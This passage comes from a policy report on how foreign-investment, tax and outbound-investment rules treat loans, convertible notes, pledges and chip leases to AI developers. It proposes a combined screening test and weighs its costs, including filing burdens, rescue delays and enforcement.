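The regimes differ most in how they treat the budget-veto loan. Under the CFIUS, Australian and outbound rules, the main issue is whether lenders normally ask for such a veto. The lender could therefore improve its position by redrafting the veto as a right to approve "spending above $50 million", which looks more like an ordinary covenant but could still cover most of the developer's computing contracts. Redrafting would help less in the United Kingdom or the EU, where officials would consider how far the lender could affect the company's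 policy.

The loan would make up 55% of the developer's liabilities ($3 billion of $5.5 billion), so it would meet Japan's test with or without a veto, unless the lender was a bank or otherwise exempt. Accountants would distinguish a veto that protects repayment from one that gives the lender real power over the business.

Only the outbound and Australian rules are likely to cover the convertible note at signing, because both can count a right to acquire shares before the holder has any votes. The note makes up 44% of the developer's liabilities, which is below Japan's threshold.

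Most of the tests don't apply to the share-backed loan until the lender is about to take the shares. Japan's test applies earlier, but to the wrong company: the shareholder instead of the developer. If the shareholder already owes $20 billion and borrows another $1 billion, the new loan is less than 5% of its liabilities, so it escapes the test even though more than a quarter of the developer's shares back it.

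The chip lease is the hardest deal to fit into these laws, since the developer could lose 40% of its computing while its owners and managers stayed the same. Japan's law might cover a loan to a Japanese vehicle, which has few other debts, but only if one non-exempt lender provided more than half of what the vehicle owed.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

None of the proposals described here deals specifically with loans to AI developers. The closest models are two American tax measures, one already law, under which a lender can count as influential without owning any shares.

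#### A 15% limit on debt to Chinese lenders

In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which denies several clean-energy tax credits to companies under foreign influence. According to Gibson Dunn's *New Debt Issuance Considerations under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), a company can lose the credits if it has issued 15% of its debt to lenders linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Those lenders include the four governments, their citizens, companies based in those countries and subsidiaries more than 50% owned by any of them.

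The law adds up the debt held by all these lenders without requiring proof that they act together. It would therefore count the debt held by the seventeen state banks in the credit line together, provided their state was on the list. But a lender from a country not on the list could provide all of a company's debt without affecting the company's tax credits.

The wording leaves important points open. The New York State Bar Association's *Tax Section Report No. 1527* (2026) asked the Treasury Department in April to define "debt", which might include unpaid bills, and to clarify whether the limit applies to later buyers of the debt. An earlier version of the bill counted debt "held" by the listed lenders, but the final law counts debt "issued" to them, which the bar association reads as covering only the first holder.

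If that is right, a Chinese state bank could buy a loan from its original lender a few weeks after signing, and the loan would not count toward the 15%. The New York State Bar Association suggests that the government could add a rule against resales the parties had arranged in advance.

The law also covers control by contract. A company can lose some credits if it pays a listed foreign party that has certain contractual powers over it, such as the right to decide how much it produces, choose who may buy its output or be the sole operator of its equipment. A similar rule for AI could cover a landlord with the sole right to run a developer's data centre.

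#### Control through a credit agreement

The United States generally doesn't tax foreign governments on income from American shares and bonds. This exemption doesn't cover income from a commercial company that the government effectively controls. Under the IRS's proposed *Income of Foreign Governments and of International Organizations* (2025), a government could have effective control of a company without owning any of its shares.

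In one of its examples, a state-owned company lends to a business under an agreement that restricts the borrower's investments, asset sales, borrowing and dividends. The lender can also veto additional borrowing, capital spending and the annual operating budget. Under the proposal, these rights together give the lender effective control. A right to be consulted would not be enough on its own.

CFIUS could reach a different result from the IRS on the same loan if lenders commonly asked for those rights, even though the Treasury Department chairs CFIUS and oversees the IRS. If the IRS wrongly found that a foreign government had control, the government would owe some tax. A lender could lose the deal if CFIUS made the same mistake.

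The proposal also treats bodies of the same foreign state as one investor, but asks for comments on whether some are independent enough to consider separately. Links between investors can matter even without common ownership. In another example, an investor earns significant revenue from a state-owned company, and its director always votes with that company's director. Together their votes make up a majority of the board, so the state-owned company has effective control.

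According to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026), the proposal drew "extensive criticism", partly because it could affect investments that governments had made under the old rules. In May 2026 the department and the tax authority proposed transitional relief for those investments (IRS, 2026).

The two tax measures would produce these results if they applied to AI developers:

| Deal | 15% debt limit, with a Chinese lender | Proposed control rule, with a foreign state as lender |
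| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit line | Not caught; 2% of the developer's debt if fully drawn | Not caught |
| Budget-veto loan | Caught; 60% | Probably caught |
| Convertible note | Caught if the note is debt for tax purposes; 50% | Not caught before conversion |
| Share-backed loan | Not caught, because the shareholder owes the debt | Depends on what the lender can make the shareholder do |
| Chip lease | Not caught, because the vehicle owes the debt | Depends on whether the lease gives the lenders power over the developer's operations |

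The results for the last two deals show the limits of counting only the developer's own borrowing. The control rule is more flexible because it can take account of business relationships, such as a state's ownership of the mineral a company extracts. The proposal's list of relevant relationships is open-ended, so it could extend to chips, even though they aren't a natural resource.

#### Outbound loans and hidden owners

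In March 2025 Republican and Democratic senators introduced the FIGHT China Act, which would have restricted American investment in Chinese technology. Alaska Native News' *Sullivan, Cornyn & Colleagues Introduce Outbound Investment Legislation to Counter China* lists "loans and debt financing" among the investments the bill covered. The bill exempted some transactions by financial institutions and applied only to American money going to China.

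Proposals to reform CFIUS have concentrated on subjects other than control without shares. In February, the Treasury Department (2026) asked how the committee could streamline its reviews, and said the answers might lead to changes in the law. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the questionnaire for the Known Investor programme would ask investors about their finances, including debt. The answers might show CFIUS how an investor is funded, but they wouldn't show who lends to an American developer.

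Swift and Soh (2026), researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, put more emphasis on hidden ownership. In *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, they call for full enforcement of the Corporate Transparency Act. They point out that people form more than two million companies a year in the United States, far too many for CFIUS to track. They also want CFIUS to review some new businesses that foreign investors set up.

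Ownership reports might identify the people behind a shell company that lends to a developer, but they would not reveal the loan itself.

Members of Congress have also pressed for action on land near sensitive sites, technology transfer, data access and dependence on foreign suppliers, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). In December 2025, the Department of Agriculture proposed fuller disclosure of indirect foreign ownership of farmland, Troutman reports. American officials might therefore soon know more about the foreign investors behind farmland than about those behind loans to AI developers.

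### The parts of a combined test

A better test for AI developers could combine features of these laws and proposals. The thresholds below are illustrative and don't come from any existing rule.

| Part | Possible trigger | Document that would prove it | Way round it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Rights held now** | A veto over the budget, senior managers or computing contracts, or access to model weights or training methods | The loan agreement and any side letters | Give the lender only a right to be consulted, and let managers work out what it wants |
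| **Rights that arise on a stated event** | A right to take at least 10% of the votes, or chips that provide at least a quarter of the developer's computing | The pledge, convertible note or lease | Leave the right out at signing and negotiate it after a breach |
| **Dependence on one financier** | More than a third of the developer's debt and undrawn credit | An audited list of debts and credit lines | Borrow from a friendly company to make the total larger |
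| **Linked financiers** | Financiers with the same owner that together pass any of the thresholds above | The syndicate agent's list of lenders, with an ownership chart for each | Use lenders that have business ties but no common owner |
| **Beneficial owner** | A foreign state that owns at least 25% of the financier or provides most of its money | A signed statement from the financier, supported by its accounts | Sell the loan after signing to a buyer that hides its owner |

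#### Current and future rights

The test should cover specific rights whether or not they are normal in loans, since what is normal can change. It would then cover some ordinary covenants, so a minimum loan size would be useful. The proposed outbound rules would apply only to investments of more than $50,000, according to KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). A rule for frontier AI developers could start at $100 million and still cover the loans that matter.

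Consultation rights are harder to classify. The IRS proposal leaves them out, but the British competition authority takes them into account. A test that counted them would cover many harmless investors who like to give advice. A compromise would be to count them only when the investor also supplies much of the developer's computing or money.

A lender can also gain new rights in return for a waiver. The test should therefore apply again whenever the parties amend the contract to add a right on the list, though it would still not cover informal advice.

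The IRS proposal suggests that joining a creditors' committee is another warning sign. In one example, a state-owned investor buys a company's traded debt and remains a passive investor for tax purposes because it stays out of the talks after the company defaults. If it joins the committee that negotiates the new terms, the IRS treats it as engaged in commercial activity. A screening law could likewise require a foreign lender to report joining such a committee.

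#### Measuring dependence

A threshold of one third has two advantages. It matches the share that can block a two-thirds vote, and it would keep the number of reports small because no more than two separate lenders can each exceed it.

A lender's share of a developer's debt can still be misleading. A developer with $100 billion in cash and a single $3 billion loan owes all its debt to one lender but hardly depends on it. The law could exempt a loan that the developer could repay from its own cash, with a check every quarter that this is still true.

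In the cash-floor example, the developer started with more cash than debt, so the loan would have been exempt at first. After three months its cash would have fallen to $2.8 billion, less than the $3 billion it owed, and the 60% lender would have had to report its position. The report would have come three months before the developer breached its covenant, when it still had time to find another lender.

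Loans from related companies should not count towards the total. The developer with the budget-veto loan owes one foreign lender $3 billion of the $5 billion it has borrowed. If its parent company lent it another $4 billion, the foreign lender's share would fall from 60% to exactly one third, just outside the threshold. The developer could repay its parent the following week. The New York State Bar Association has asked the Treasury about the same trick under the 15% debt limit.

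#### Finding the people behind the loan

Lenders usually know more about their own owners than borrowers do, so lenders should have the duty to disclose ownership. *Lender Rep on Specified Foreign Entity Status* (Burton, 2025) reports that borrowers who want the clean-energy credits already ask lenders to state that they aren't specified foreign entities and to promise not to become ones. It was written only two months after the law passed, which suggests that lenders and borrowers can adapt quickly.

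A signed statement can be false, and it covers only the lender that signs it. Officials would also need to learn about later sales of the loan and outside investors who have agreed to bear the lender's losses. A foreign state that quietly promises to cover those losses could influence a lender without owning any of it or appearing on the syndicate's list.

#### Trying the test

This combined test would let the credit line through and catch the other four invented deals. The convertible note meets the dependence threshold, the shareholder's pledge exceeds 10% of the votes, and the leased chips provide more than a quarter of the developer's computing.

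A test based on each lender's share of a company's debt would not have caught the foreign banks in OpenAI's 2024 credit line if the nine banks had equal portions of the credit line and OpenAI had no other debt. Each bank would have held about 11% of the debt, and the test would not have added the four foreign banks' portions together because they have different owners.

A test that catches four deals out of five may be less excessive than it seems, because the consequences could depend on who the beneficial owner is. A private pension fund might only have to report its loan, while a fund controlled by a hostile state might have to wait for approval.

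### What wider screening would cost

#### More expensive loans

A developer that borrows from fewer lenders will probably pay more interest. If screening raised the rate on a $3 billion loan by a quarter of a percentage point, the developer would pay an extra $7.5 million a year. A large developer could easily afford that, but the company that builds its data centre might not be able to.

The 15% debt limit offers some early evidence that companies avoid more lenders than the law requires. The law allows some Chinese lending, but Gibson Dunn advised affected companies to have their banks prohibit sales of new bonds into mainland China and Hong Kong. Without official guidance, companies couldn't be sure how to calculate the 15%, so a complete ban was safer. The advice doesn't show how much this raised their borrowing costs. A vague test for AI loans could also lead companies to avoid lenders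 the law allows.

#### Harmless filings

Few deals now notified to CFIUS lead to conditions. In 2025 CFIUS negotiated security agreements in cases covering 15 notices, about 7% of the total, according to National Law Review. The rate for ordinary loans would probably be lower.

If ten developers each had twenty foreign lenders and every lender had to file, CFIUS would receive 200 extra cases, more than half its total for 2025. With the one-third threshold, at most twenty lenders, if none were linked, would have to file because a developer depended on them, though others might have to file because of their rights. The threshold would limit the workload more than faster forms would.

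#### Delay in a rescue

A developer that is running out of cash may need a loan within days. Officials could let the lender provide the money immediately but suspend its vetoes and rights over shares until they finish their review.

In the cash-floor example, a $1 billion emergency loan after the breach would make the developer's cash last six and a half months instead of four, which is longer than the full CFIUS process. But current CFIUS guidance doesn't let parties postpone a mandatory filing by postponing the investor's rights, so a new law would need an explicit exception. Some lenders would refuse to lend until they had their usual protections, and the exception wouldn't help a developer that could find no other lender.

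#### More direct rules

Rules on data and exports can sometimes address a harm more directly. PYMNTS describes Justice Department regulations that limit access by "countries of concern" to large collections of sensitive personal data and government-related data. These rules could affect how companies finance data centres. The Commerce Department can also intervene in foreign technology supply chains, though it had not completed any rules specifically for data centres when PYMNTS reported on its powers.

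If the government fears that a lender will obtain customers' medical records, banning access is simpler than arguing about whether the lender controls the company. A ban can also work when the threat comes from a supplier or a customer. Model weights are less well protected since the Commerce Department removed its export control on them, and a new rule on access to them might do more good than screening every loan.

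Export controls can prevent a lender from shipping seized chips to China, but the American developer would still have lost the chips. The controls also don't stop a lender from demanding research cuts. The case for screening debt is therefore stronger when the concern is that a lender could direct a developer's decisions or deprive it of resources than when the concern is that the lender could gain access to its technology.

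### Filing, notice or standard contract terms

A government that decides to act could choose from three main tools:

| | Filing and approval | Notice only | Standard contract terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **What the law requires** | The lender waits for permission before it gets its rights | The lender reports the deal and goes ahead | The loan bars the lender from model weights, code and other technical information |
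| **Harm it addresses best** | Direction and denial | None directly, but officials know which lenders to watch | Access |
| **Main cost** | Delay and uncertainty | Paperwork | Little, unless the lender needs technical information |
| **Main weakness** | Officials may spend their time on harmless loans | Officials may lack the power to act on what they learn | The parties may break the terms or later agree to change them |

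A notice-only duty is the best starting point for large private loans, because officials know too little to tell which loans deserve a review. The existing outbound programme shows that such a duty can be manageable, since it brings in only about five notices a month. Companies also have a reason to comply, because the government has already fined one investor for failing to report.

Lenders may still worry that a notice is the first step towards a ban, as it could be for American investors in Chinese AI. A new debt law could reduce this fear by stating which facts would allow officials to block a loan.

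Advance approval makes more sense when a state-controlled lender gains a veto or could take a large share of a developer's votes or computing power. These deals should be rare, and a report after signing might come too late to prevent harm.

Standard terms that bar lenders from technical information would suit almost every loan, because a bank doesn't need model weights to assess whether a developer can repay it. CFIUS already gives such terms some legal effect in its exemption for bank syndicates. A debt law could offer lighter treatment to lenders that accept the bar, which would give lenders and developers a reason to include it.

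Enforcement would be the difficult part. National Law Review reports that CFIUS was monitoring 234 security agreements in 2025 and made 40 site visits, down from 79 the year before. It could not closely supervise hundreds of loan contracts as well. An independent auditor could check who has access to a developer's systems, but would need the right to report directly to the government.

The parties could also remove the bar later. A developer that needs a waiver to survive might give its lender technical access in exchange. To prevent this, the law would have to require government approval for any change to those terms, even if the original loan needed only a notice.
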